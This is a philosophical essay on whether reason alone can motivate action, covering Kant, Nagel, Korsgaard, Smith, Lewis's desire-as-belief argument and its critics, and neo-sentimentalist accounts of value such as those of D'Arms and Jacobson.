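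Kant admits that nobody can explain *how* a law of reason could determine the will by itself, and says that this is the same insoluble problem as how free will is possible (5:72). Ware quotes students' notes in which Kant calls the answer "the philosopher's stone". Kant claims to show only what the law must do to the feelings of a being that has them. A supreme being, or any other being without feelings and inclinations, would not feel respect for the law and would not need to, because nothing in it would resist the law.

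### Does respect do the motivating?

Kant's interpreters disagree about whether the feeling of respect for the moral law moves people to act or only accompanies a motive they already have. Andrews Reath defends the intellectualist reading, on which recognising the law's authority is enough to move a person, and the feeling of respect is the effect of that recognition on their other desires. Richard McCarty defends the affectivist reading, on which recognising the law produces the feeling and the feeling then moves the person.

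Both readings have good textual support. Intellectualists can cite Kant's repeated statements that the law determines the will directly, and the note at 4:401, where he says that respect is this direct determination together with the person's consciousness of it. Affectivists can cite 5:75, where he says that the law produces a feeling "conducive to the influence of the law on the will". Ware reasonably asks why the law would need this help if recognising it were already enough to motivate us. At 4:460 Kant also says that beings like us can will what reason prescribes only if reason can produce a feeling of pleasure in doing our duty.

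An affectivist has to say which part of respect motivates people, and the pain of humiliation is unlikely to be it. Ware compares this pain to the frustration of a driver who wants to speed but sees a police officer and slows down. The driver is frustrated only because he has already decided to slow down, so the frustration can't be why he did. Ware thinks the positive side of respect motivates people. When they see through their self-conceit, they realise that they can act independently of their inclinations, and they take a kind of pleasure in this that moves them to follow the moral law. His view is affectivist, but he rejects McCarty's picture of respect as one force competing with others, because it describes the agent from the outside, and Kant thought we couldn't know such causes from that standpoint.

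Most recent scholars give feeling some positive role in Kant's account of moral motivation. Walschots attributes this largely to their use of students' notes from Kant's lectures, which set out his psychology more fully than his books do. On Walschots's own reading, moral motivation begins with cognition, which leads to feeling, which in turn leads to desire. This desire differs in kind from ordinary desires because its source is reason alone.

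If the affectivist reading is right, Kant agrees with Hume that reason never moves a human being without some feeling in between. Stephen Engstrom, whom Walschots cites, even says Kant agrees with Hume that reason is "perfectly inert". But they disagree about where the feeling comes from. Hume thought beliefs arouse passions through the expectation of pleasure or pain. Kant thought that recognising the moral law produces respect in anyone capable of feeling, whatever they expect to enjoy and whatever they cared about before. Such a motive would be much more reliable than one that depends on a person happening to be benevolent.

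A Humean can ask why recognising the law should affect anyone's feelings at all. Presumably people are disposed to respond to it in this way, and Hume sometimes counted this kind of disposition to acquire motives as a passion. Kant himself later wrote that people must have moral feeling, conscience, love of their neighbour and self-respect to be receptive to duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Kant, nobody can have a duty to acquire these feelings, since without them a person could not respond to any duty. Although Kant still insisted that people become aware of these feelings only through their awareness of the law, this concedes a lot to the Humean. The intellectualist reading avoids the concession, but it leaves no feeling to cite when a Humean asks what moves people to act.

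### Nagel on desires that come from reasons

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), tried to answer the Humean without relying on a special moral feeling. He conceded that whenever people act intentionally, they desire to do what they are doing, but he denied that this desire always explains the action. He distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over a person, from motivated desires, which a person arrives at by deliberating.

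Philippa Foot, who admired the argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He isn't hungry now. He does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but on Nagel's view this follows trivially from the fact that the prospect of hunger got him to the shop. His recognition that he will be hungry may explain both the shopping and the desire. The desire would then be logically necessary for him to act for that reason, but it need not have helped cause the action. Nagel thought that other people's interests could move us in the same way, through our recognition that others are as real as we are.

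In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden sets out Nagel's reasoning and criticizes it. From "I do X because I believe it is likely to bring about Y", it follows that I desire Y. Nagel infers that the second statement adds nothing to the first, so the desire is only its "logical or conceptual shadow". Pigden objects that this works only if our ordinary concept of desire is not causal, and he thinks it is causal. The general point seems right. If a patient has sunburn, it follows logically that the sun has shone on the patient, but the sun still caused the burn. Similarly, a desire whose existence follows from a description of an action might also be one of its causes.

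So Nagel's argument defeats a quick proof of the Humean theory, which says that a desire must have moved the man because he did what he wanted. It doesn't show that the theory is false. A Humean can point to another man who knows just as well that he will be hungry but stays at home because he doesn't care about tomorrow. The two men have the same belief, and a desire seems to distinguish them. Nagel has to answer that the second man is being irrational.

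Pigden is suspicious of this kind of answer. He imagines a rational mantis from Mars who enjoys eating human brains and knows it would be wrong to eat his. Followers of Nagel can say that this knowledge might stop her even if she has no desire to do right, and that if it doesn't, she isn't fully rational. Pigden complains that this defends morality by redefining "rational", since the mantis may be excellent at logic, physics and planning.

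### Korsgaard on doubting practical reason

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, distinguished content scepticism, the doubt that reason alone can determine what people should do, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason alone can move them to do it. She argued that Humeans get the order of these doubts wrong, because motivational scepticism has no independent force. On her view, anyone who doubts that reason can motivate must first doubt that it requires anything beyond taking the means to ends people already have.

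In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell reconstructs Korsgaard's argument. She accepts that reasons for action must be able to motivate people, but only if they are "rational persons". Rage, grief or illness can prevent a good reason from having any effect, even when it serves an end the person already has. For example, a patient might want to get well and know that the pills beside her bed would cure her, but not take them. Korsgaard calls failures like this "true irrationality" and thinks Hume can't allow for them, because he would have to say that the patient didn't really want to get well or that she wanted something else more.

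Korsgaard then compares action with belief. A rational person who follows a sound argument believes the conclusion, and nobody thinks this requires a special psychological mechanism. She argues that, similarly, if there are principles of pure practical reason, rational people will be moved by them just because they are rational. Bernard Williams had objected that a reason can move people only by engaging something already in their "subjective motivational set". Korsgaard replies that this set could include, besides desires, a capacity to respond to reason, which every rational being would have.

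Russell replies with an analogy. Flames ignite things because they are hot. Suppose someone claims that there are also cold flames, which ignite things just as well. When we ask how, the person says that flames must ignite flammable objects, and that anything that doesn't catch fire wasn't flammable. This doesn't explain how cold flames ignite anything, and Russell thinks Korsgaard's answer has the same flaw. She guarantees by definition that pure practical reasons move rational people, but doesn't explain how such reasons could set a human body in motion. He also accuses her of begging the question, because there might be truths about what reason requires that can't motivate anyone, and her definition of a reason rules this out in advance. Russell doesn't claim to have shown that Hume was correct, only that motivational scepticism is a problem in its own right.

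He seems right about that, although Korsgaard's case of the patient causes some trouble for Humeans too. They say that the desire to get well motivates the patient and the belief about the pills directs that motivation. But someone who wants to get well isn't always motivated to take the pills, and when they are, Humeans also have to take it as a basic fact that wanting an end leads people to want the means. Their advantage is that everyone agrees people work this way, at least most of the time, while it is disputed whether people have a similar capacity to respond to pure reason.

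### Agents who hold themselves together

In later work Korsgaard said more about why a principle would motivate anyone. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and once they do, the impulse alone no longer settles what they will do. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she argues that a movement is my action only if I bring it about as a whole person, rather than some impulse in me doing so. I become a whole by committing to principles about which impulses to act on.

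Korsgaard describes a student called Jeremy who sits down to revise for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He is drawn into a bookshop, but before he can find the book he wants, he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without a drink, now in too much pain to study. Each step made sense at the time. But if Jeremy would abandon any plan whenever a new impulse came along, there would be little difference between deciding what to do and acting on his latest impulse. She thinks that to decide anything, he has to adopt a principle that covers similar occasions in future and keep to it unless he finds a good reason to change it, so some stability over time is part of being an agent.

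A Humean can agree that agents need some unity but deny that it has to come from principles, since a parent's love for a child can organise decades of choices. Being committed to a principle also looks like a conative state. If Jeremy believed that he should study but the belief did not dispose him to do so, it would not unify what he does that evening. Korsgaard can accept this, because she thinks that people create the commitment in deciding and don't need a prior desire for it. In that case, her agent's goals could be purely cognitive in the weak sense but not in the strict one.

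David Enoch raised a different worry in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose Jeremy admits that he isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense and is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much of what agents do but lacks their commitment to principles. He seems to need a reason to become an agent before the standards of agency can matter to him, and a Humean will say that this reason has to come from something he wants. Korsgaard replies that nobody can opt out of agency, because a person has to choose even to follow every impulse. She is probably right that Jeremy can't avoid choosing, but it is less clear that he has to choose on lasting principles.

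## Does a desire have to be felt?

Korsgaard's agent could presumably commit to a principle and act on it without feeling much. On Michael Smith's view, this commitment would still be a desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), he argued that any state that gives an agent a goal is a desire, and that people can have desires without feeling them.

### Smith's argument from goals

Smith's argument is about motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain why someone acts. A man who takes a useless remedy because he wants to get well has a motivating reason to take it, even though there is no good reason to. The argument has three premises:

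1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

It follows that every motivating reason includes a desire.

The argument relies on direction of fit, which philosophers usually illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

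Smith replaces this metaphor with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it to be so tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring it about. When Nora looks into her cup and finds it empty, she stops believing that there is tea in it, but she still wants tea and puts the kettle on.

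Both tendencies have exceptions. Some people keep a belief despite the evidence, and some football supporters stop caring about winning once their team starts to lose. Alex Gregory argued in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) that the difference between belief and desire should be understood in normative terms. On an account of this kind, a belief held against the evidence is still a belief because the person *ought* to give it up.

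Another objection is that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires but aren't quite desires. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith doesn't regard this as a deep objection. He borrows Donald Davidson's term "pro-attitude" to cover all such states and restates the Humean theory in terms of it. The broader term makes the theory easier to defend but gives opponents less to disagree with. A Kantian can agree that respect for the moral law is a pro-attitude and still hold that reason alone produced it. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith hadn't highlighted the central issue between the two sides and that his arguments wouldn't settle it.

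### Why Smith thinks desires are dispositions

Smith's conclusion would not help an agent without feelings if desires were feelings, as itches are. He gives several reasons to think they aren't. One is that people can be wrong about what they want, whereas they are rarely wrong about whether they itch. Smith imagines a man who goes out of his way every day to buy his newspaper at a particular stand. There are mirrors behind the counter, and he would stop going if someone took them away. He evidently wants to look at himself, though he denies it.

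Desires also last through long periods when people don't feel them. A father who wants his children to do well may feel this desire when he thinks about how vulnerable they are, but he still has it while he fills in a tax return. And a feeling alone doesn't explain what a desire is for. Two people could feel the same restless ache when one wants tea and the other wants a letter from home.

Smith therefore takes a desire to be a set of dispositions to act in certain ways, given certain beliefs. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to put the kettle on if she believes there is tea in the cupboard, and to go to the shop if she believes there isn't. The MIT notes add that dispositions are closely related to facts about what someone would do, but probably aren't the same as those facts. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it, and a paralysed person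 may want tea as much as Nora does without being able to make it.

On this theory, a being that has never felt anything could have desires. Smith's examples don't quite establish that, because they are about people who can feel but don't feel a particular desire at a particular time. An opponent can agree that desires are dispositions but say that they are dispositions to *feel*. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. The father keeps this disposition while he fills in his tax return, but Chalmers's Vulcans, who never feel pleasure, would lack it.

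### Sinhababu on desire and pleasure

Neil Sinhababu is a Humean who gives pleasure a large role in desire. His theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* has two parts. The first is that action requires a desire, and no mental states besides that desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire. Nora can reason from wanting tea to wanting to go to the shop, but she couldn't reason from beliefs alone to wanting tea. This second part conflicts with Kant and Nagel, who thought that reason could produce a motive without an earlier one.

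Sinhababu later developed the theory in a book, *Humean Nature*. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that desire affects pleasure and attention as well as motivation, and that vivid representations amplify these effects. So if Nora wants tea, she will enjoy the thought of it and notice things connected with it, and the smell of someone else's tea will make all this stronger. This seems a more complete description of human desire than Smith's, because a disposition to act explains why Nora puts the kettle on but not why she enjoys thinking about the tea beforehand.

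The pleasure is less clearly part of what makes her state a desire. The review mentions people who greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never bring about, even for a bribe and with a magic ring that let them act unseen. If they don't want these things, then pleasure in imagining something isn't enough for desire, which is a problem for Smithies's theory. He could reply that they do want them, but that their other desires always outweigh these. That is plausible for someone who daydreams about revenge, but less so for someone who enjoys imagining a shipwreck.

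These daydreamers feel pleasure without being disposed to act, and a machine might be the reverse. Sinhababu doesn't claim that the Humean theory is a necessary truth, so even if every human desire has a pleasant side, it doesn't follow that every possible agent needs pleasure in order to act. Someone could still reserve the word "desire" for states that involve pleasure, but Smith could then call the machine's state a pro-attitude, and the remaining disagreement would be mostly about a word. But pleasure and attention may also help people maintain their goals, in which case a machine would need something else to maintain its own.

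### Warm and cold desires

David Lewis, who also defended the Humean theory, opens *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in Lewis 1999) with a case in which someone seems to act against all their desires. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and is affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that a belief moved you to vote against all your desires.

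Lewis replies that some desires are "warm", meaning that you feel enthusiasm and take pleasure in the prospect of satisfying them, while others, such as the desire to hire the best candidate, are "cold". He adds, "Nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us." In *Desire as belief II* (1999, first published 1996), he suggests using "desire" for all of Hume's passions, including the calm ones.

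Someone who accepts the Humean theory can therefore allow goals without felt emotion, and only has to deny that a goal can consist of beliefs alone. The hiring example doesn't show that such a goal is impossible, because an anti-Humean can reply that your "cold desire" to appoint Meane is just your belief that it would be good.

### Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

My judgment that I ought to help a stranger who has fallen could be a besire, since it seems both to describe the situation and to move me to help.

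Smith calls the idea of a state with both directions of fit "plain incoherent". If I perceive that something is not the case, a belief that it is tends to disappear, but a desire for it to be the case tends to remain, and one state can't do both. This objection works only if the belief and the desire have the same content. Defenders of these states, called besires, can say that I believe *that I ought to help* and desire *to help*. There is nothing incoherent in a state that would disappear if I discovered that the stranger was only acting, but would remain and move me if I saw that nobody had helped yet.

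Defenders of besires have a harder time explaining how someone can keep the belief but lose the motive, as seems to happen to the depressed doctor who still thinks patients' health is worth pursuing. They could say that the doctor no longer believes this in quite the same way, but it is hard to see how anyone would check. Or they could say that belief and motive go together only in rational people. This comes close to admitting that belief and motive are two states, but a rational agent's desires might still always match what the agent believes to be good. Lewis tried to show that even this match is impossible.

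### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for something the agent is sure is false to 1 for something the agent is sure is true. Lewis measures how much an agent wants something on the same scale. Let A say that Meane gets the job, and let G say that it would be good for Meane to get the job. On the thesis he calls Desire as Belief, a rational agent's desire for A is exactly as strong as the agent's belief in G:

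V(A) = C(G)

V is the value the agent gives to something and C is the agent's credence in it. Lewis meant the thesis to cover besires too. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) quotes him as saying that it makes no difference whether we speak of desires necessarily connected to beliefs, beliefs that function as desires, or states that are both at once.

Suppose you have no idea whether Meane got the job (A) or whether it would be good if Meane got it (G), and you think all four combinations are equally likely. A colleague you trust completely then tells you only that A or G is true, and perhaps both, and you learn nothing else.

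| Combination | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| G and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

The news rules out only the last combination, so you divide the credence you gave it equally among the other three. Your credence in G was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and it is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If your desire for A matches your credence in G, it should also have risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

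In the decision theory that Lewis uses, the value of A is an average over the cases in which A is true, and each case counts in proportion to how likely it is if A is true:

V(A) = V(A and G) × C(G given A) + V(A and not G) × C(not G given A)

Let the value of "A and G" be 1 and the value of "A and not G" be 0. Before the news, the two cases are equally likely, so V(A) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2. After the news they are still equally likely, at 1/3 each, so V(A) is still 1/2. Your desire no longer matches your belief, although you have done nothing irrational.

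The colleague's news raises your credence in G only because it implies that G is true if Meane didn't get the job. It gives you no information about whether the appointment is good if Meane did get the job, and that is what matters to how much you should want it. Hájek and Pettit point out that the thesis fails for the same reason even if desire only has to be close or proportional to credence.

### What the argument assumes

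The argument assumes that G is the same proposition before and after the news, and that the values of complete outcomes (1 and 0 in the example) stay fixed, so that learning changes only how likely the outcomes are. It also assumes that a rational person could learn "A or G" on its own, and that the person updates by conditionalization, the standard rule used in the table.

The agent also has to give some credence to all four combinations. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this requirement is harmless, because the thesis would already face a serious problem if it held only for people who had ruled out one of the combinations. He is less sure that every proposition could be all that someone learns.

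Lewis's simplest proof also uses Invariance, the principle that learning A is true doesn't change the value of A. If Desire as Belief holds both before and after someone learns A, then C(G) = C(G given A). In the example, both are 1/2 at first, but the colleague's news raises C(G) to 2/3 and leaves C(G given A) at 1/2.

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek argued in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that an anti-Humean could avoid Lewis's result by using causal decision theory, in which an option's value depends on what it would bring about, not what it is evidence for. But Williams proved that versions of the result also hold under several common formulations of that theory.

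### Price's reply

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the equation. On his version, the strength of a desire for A should match credence in G *on the supposition that A is true*:

V(A) = C(G given A)

In the hiring example, both sides are 1/2 before and after the news. This repair seems the most natural, because someone deciding how much to want an outcome usually needs to know whether it would be good if it happened.

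*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's version meant that all rational agents measure outcomes against one objective good, so two of them with the same starting assumptions and evidence couldn't want different things. He didn't try to refute this view, and even called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic", but he thought it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism.

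Campbell replies that all agents might share one standard of goodness, or each might have their own. Lewis's complaint applies only if they share one. If each has their own, two agents could agree about all the facts and want different things, although each one's desires would still follow from their beliefs about what meets their standard. This seems right as a point of logic, but a Humean will ask what makes a standard *mine*, and the obvious answer is that I care about it.

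Campbell also defends the original equation. He derives from it that credence in G must always equal the credence that something good happens, given A. If so, it is a mistake to treat A and G in the table as separate propositions that an agent can combine freely. But Lewis argued in 1976 that credence in a proposition cannot systematically match a conditional credence in this way. If he was right, the original equation fails for that reason instead. Campbell acknowledges this but says the 1976 result is controversial.

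### Hájek and Pettit's reply

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but deny that G has to stay the same. On some theories, what "good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind. G. E. Moore described one on which "It is good that Meane gets the job" means "I approve of Meane getting the job". If your state of mind changes when you hear the news, the sentence may then express a different proposition, and your credence in the new proposition could still match your desire.

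Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For a desire of any strength, you will usually believe some proposition to exactly that degree, but there may be no reason to think that the proposition is about goodness.

Hájek and Pettit's best answer concerns the word "right". Many philosophers think that the right option for someone is the one that does the most expected good by their own estimate of the probabilities. If so, which options are right for you depends on your credences. That gives the reply some support apart from its use in saving the equation, but the reply now matches desire with beliefs that are partly about the agent's own mind. Hájek and Pettit suggest that Hume could have accepted this, since he surely wanted to separate desire from belief about a world independent of desire. The reply also makes belief poorly suited to keeping a goal stable, because if "good"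 means whatever I approve of, believing that something is good can't keep me approving of it.

### Bradley and List's reply

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) treat a possible world as a pair, with all the ordinary facts, such as who got the job, in one part and all the facts about value in the other. They then consider an agent for whom the two parts are probabilistically independent, so the probability of a world is the probability of its ordinary facts multiplied by the probability of its evaluative facts. If A is purely factual and G is purely evaluative, learning ordinary facts never changes the agent's credence in G. Desire as Belief and Invariance can both hold before and after such learning. The colleague's news caused trouble because "A or G" mixes the two kinds of fact.

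Bradley and List think Invariance becomes implausible when ordinary facts and value are connected. In their decathlon example, you are poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, so you would like it to be true that high jumping counts for more in what makes a good athlete. If you learned that you were going to do well in the 100 metres, you might prefer that the 100 metres counted for more. So news about what will happen can change how much you value a world, even if you know everything about that world.

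The model shows that the thesis is consistent, but only for an agent whose opinions about value never respond to ordinary evidence. Few people are like that. Someone who learns that lobsters can feel pain may well come to think that boiling them is bad. Bradley and List could reply that the person's purely evaluative belief, that causing pain is bad, stays the same and only its application changes. A goal made of such beliefs would survive any discovery that the agent could describe in advance. But the model starts with a complete list of possible worlds, so it does not cover an agent such as the guardian of vital force, whose list turns out to use the wrong terms.

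Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, also criticise Invariance, arguing that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis used. But they don't rescue the simple thesis. They give a counterexample to every version of the thesis that recognises only two levels of goodness, and this counterexample doesn't rely on Invariance.

### Can a goal consist of beliefs?

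Lewis's argument is strong against one simple design for a goal made of beliefs, in which the agent wants each thing exactly as strongly as it believes a fixed proposition that the thing is good. It doesn't prove that beliefs can't motivate, because a slightly more complicated design avoids the problem. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. An agent could therefore derive the strength of all its desires from its beliefs about how good each complete outcome would be and how likely each one is.

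Broome thinks that Humeans should accept this as well as anti-Humeans, and Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar point about Desire as Belief itself. Smith denied that believing something to be good is the same as wanting it, but he never denied that rationality might require people to want what they believe to be good. Decision theory can't settle whether the belief is the desire. Williams notes that its mathematics describes a role for beliefs and a role for desires but doesn't specify which states of mind fill them, so a belief might turn out to fill the role of a desire.

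Suppose a program stores a number for every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected number. If its engineers simply picked the numbers, no evidence could show that the numbers were mistaken, and they function as desires. If the numbers are instead the program's estimates of how good the outcomes really are, and it revises them as it learns more, they are much more like beliefs. A Humean will insist that this second program also has a desire, namely its disposition to pursue whatever it estimates to be best. Neither program has to feel anything, but only the second could stop pursuing an outcome because it had learned that the outcome wasn't good.

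## What do modern sentimentalists say fixes a value?

If a program revises its estimates of how good outcomes are, it needs a standard that could show those estimates to be wrong. Sentimentalists look for this standard in feeling, but people's feelings differ, change over time and are sometimes misplaced. Many sentimentalists since the 1980s have therefore said that a thing has value if some feeling towards it is *fitting*, whether or not anyone has that feeling.

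### From causing a feeling to meriting it

Jesse Prinz ties value most closely to the feelings people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that an action is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. Prinz is a relativist, and his view makes more sense if "wrong" always means wrong *for* someone. Otherwise almost every action would seem to be both wrong and right, because almost every action has somebody who disapproves of it and somebody who approves. Kauppinen explains that for Prinz an emotion represents whatever it has the function of detecting. When Mary is angry about a theft, her anger represents the theft as something she is disposed to disapprove of. If she does have that disposition, her judgment is true for her.

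Suppose Mary is angry with a man for taking a bicycle and then learns that it was his own. On views like Prinz's, she can admit that she was mistaken, because she wouldn't have disapproved if she had known. But these views also imply that if her dispositions change so that theft no longer bothers her, theft is no longer wrong for her. C. D. Broad pointed out that if people came to approve of slavery, we would say that they had become worse people, not that slavery had become right. These views also make moral mistakes too easy to correct, since Mary could find out what is wrong for her by introspection.

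One way to repair sentimentalism is to appeal to an ideal observer's reactions. On Roderick Firth's version (1952), an action is wrong if an impartial person who knew all the facts and imagined them vividly would react against it. A whole society could then be wrong to approve of slavery. But it is unclear why anyone should care how this imaginary person would react. Richard Joyce compares it to learning that drunken Vikings would mock what you are about to do, which might reasonably leave you unmoved.

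Modern sentimentalists appeal to fittingness to avoid this gap. If Mary thinks that anger at slavery is fitting, she already thinks there is a reason to be angry about it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson coined the name neo-sentimentalism for the view that, for example, to judge something shameful is to judge that shame is a fitting response to it. The judgment can therefore occur without the feeling, and vice versa. A man may feel ashamed of his accent without thinking it shameful, or think his cowardice shameful without feeling ashamed at the time.

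### Values and feelings that shape each other

David Wiggins and John McDowell compare values to colours. Many philosophers think redness can't be explained without mentioning how red things look to us. Wiggins and McDowell think values are also essentially connected to human responses, but that a valuable thing merits the response as well as causing it.

Modern sentimentalists such as McDowell and Wiggins explain a value and the response to it together, rather than deriving either from the other. McDowell calls them "siblings", and Wiggins argues that we can't identify the response without the concept of the value. For example, a child starts by laughing when people fall over. Other people's jokes, and their groans at hers, teach her to find some humour too obvious, and she begins to notice a dry wit that she used to miss. Her sense of humour and her idea of what is funny develop together.

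McDowell, one of the leading figures in this branch of sentimentalism, also rejects the Humean theory of motivation. He thinks that a way of seeing things can move people without help from a separate desire. He contrasts a virtuous spouse, who sees no reason to have an affair, with one who stays faithful through willpower. He thinks the two see the situation differently, and that nobody could fully share the first spouse's view of it without also sharing the motivation.

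On this view, new information can show that something merits a response nobody had given it. A change of feeling doesn't change the value, because people may stop feeling what a thing still merits. But a big enough change might leave them unable to recognise the value. In *Priorities*, Yao (2024) takes from McDowell the idea that nobody can grasp a concept such as "shameful" without absorbing some of the values and practices that give it a point. If a society lost all those values and practices, its members could not tell whether they had lost anything worth keeping.

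### Present feelings or future ones?

Sentimentalists who think that values depend on human responses have to say whose responses count, and when. Suppose a drug in the water makes everyone enjoy watching bullies torment children. If values depend on whatever responses people have at the time, tormenting children becomes good when the drug takes effect, but if they depend on the responses we actually have now, it stays bad, because it horrifies us. Philosophers call the second option "rigidifying", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Wiggins. It matches how people ordinarily talk. According to *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts*, we are adamant that different moral sentiments would not have made things morally different.

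Peter Railton objects to rigidifying because he thinks what is good for people depends on how they respond, as sweetness does. If sugar came to taste bitter to everyone, it would no longer be sweet for us. He still denies that cruelty could become right by becoming popular, because its victims would still hate pain. That seems right about the drug, but only if the drug doesn't also make the children enjoy being tormented.

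Rigidifying also provides less stability than it seems. The drugged population can rigidify too, and when they call tormenting children good, they mean that it suits the feelings *they* actually have. Our value keeps its content, but everyone could stop caring about it. A slaveholder in 1750 could have treated the normal feelings of his own society as the permanent standard, unless he also had to correct them for ignorance and partiality.

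### Gibbard and Blackburn on endorsing a feeling

Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn start with what people do when they make a moral judgment. In 1990, Gibbard proposed that to think stealing is wrong is to think it rational to feel guilty about stealing and to resent others who steal, unless they have an excuse. In his view, to think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it, and to accept a norm is to tend to act and feel in ways one is prepared to openly endorse in discussion. Gibbard thinks this tendency evolved because it helped people coordinate. Someone who has left a strict religion might still feel guilty about dancing but accept norms that don't permit this guilt.

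Gibbard later treated these judgments as plans for real and imaginary situations. For example, Mary might plan to resent a friend who lies to her, but not one who misleads her by accident. When she learns which has happened, she applies her plan without changing it. A plan like this can survive a change in her feelings and any discovery she has allowed for, but it may not guide her in a situation she couldn't have described beforehand.

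For Blackburn, a moral judgment involves attitudes towards other attitudes. Someone who morally disapproves of pollution doesn't want to pollute, likes other people to share this aversion, and would prefer not to lose it. If the aversion starts to fade, the preference for keeping it gives them a motive to resist. Blackburn can also answer Broad by treating "Slavery would be wrong even if we approved of it" as a moral claim, which someone who hates slavery can sincerely make on the basis of their present attitudes.

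This seems a good answer to the charge that Blackburn makes slavery right whenever people like it. But it concerns what we should say *now* about a future change of heart, and the change could still happen. If people's attitudes towards their own attitudes changed at the same time, they would have no motive left to resist it.

### D'Arms and Jacobson on the right kind of reason

In "Sentiment and Value" (2000), D'Arms and Jacobson grouped Wiggins, McDowell, Gibbard and Blackburn together despite their disagreements about metaphysics. All four need to explain what makes a feeling appropriate, but people can have reasons for a feeling that have nothing to do with value. In an example by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, an evil demon threatens to harm you unless you admire it. This gives you an excellent reason to admire the demon, but doesn't make it admirable. Similarly, it might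 be wrong to laugh at a racist joke that is funny. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring from the wrongness of laughing that the joke isn't funny.

They solve this by considering each emotion separately. An emotion presents its object as being a certain way, and it is fitting if the object is that way. Envy, for instance, presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be fitting even if it is petty and makes you miserable. If you find out that the new job is dreadful, your colleague is no longer enviable, even if you still feel envy.

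To apply this test, we need to know how each emotion presents its object. Cognitivists about emotion think that emotions consist partly of judgments, so that fear includes the judgment that something is dangerous. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson reject this, partly because they want to explain judgments about what is fearsome in terms of fear. They also appeal to "recalcitrant" emotions, such as fear of flying, which can persist even when the person judges otherwise. Olson (2023), in a review also titled *Rational Sentimentalism*, points out that a cognitivist apparently has to say that nervous passengers believe both that flying is dangerous and that it isn't.

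D'Arms and Jacobson think that an emotion is a special kind of motivation, with its own goal and its own urgent ways of pursuing it. The goal of fear is to avoid a threat, and it can make people run, freeze or shout before they have thought the situation through. They provisionally list thirteen "natural emotions" that occur in every culture: amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow. They try to work out what each emotion is about by studying what sets it off, how it feels and what it motivates people to do. They conclude, for example, that anger is about offences, and leave it to ethics to decide what counts as an offence.

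They also have to explain why these emotions would give anyone a genuine reason to act. They answer that some of the human concerns behind the emotions are "deep" and "wide". A concern is deep if removing it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if it also shows up in many other commitments and tendencies. For example, people care about what others do to them and why, and this concern affects much more than their anger.

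This account makes values fairly stable. New information changes which things are enviable or fearsome, but not what envy and fear are about. A value also survives changes in one person's feelings, and a species' natural emotions are hard to change. But this stability comes from human nature, and D'Arms and Jacobson think these emotions give reasons only to normal human beings. Other creatures might have quite different emotions or none.

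Olson doubts that deep and wide concerns can support so much. Fear of outsiders is also widespread and may be just as hard to get rid of, but few people would conclude that foreigners merit fear. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that critical reflection undermines some universal tendencies. Olson asks why it couldn't also undermine the desire to retaliate, which they regard as essential to anger. Yao similarly argues that when people sincerely wonder whether they are justified in caring about something, it is hardly ever a good answer that they already care and can't help it.

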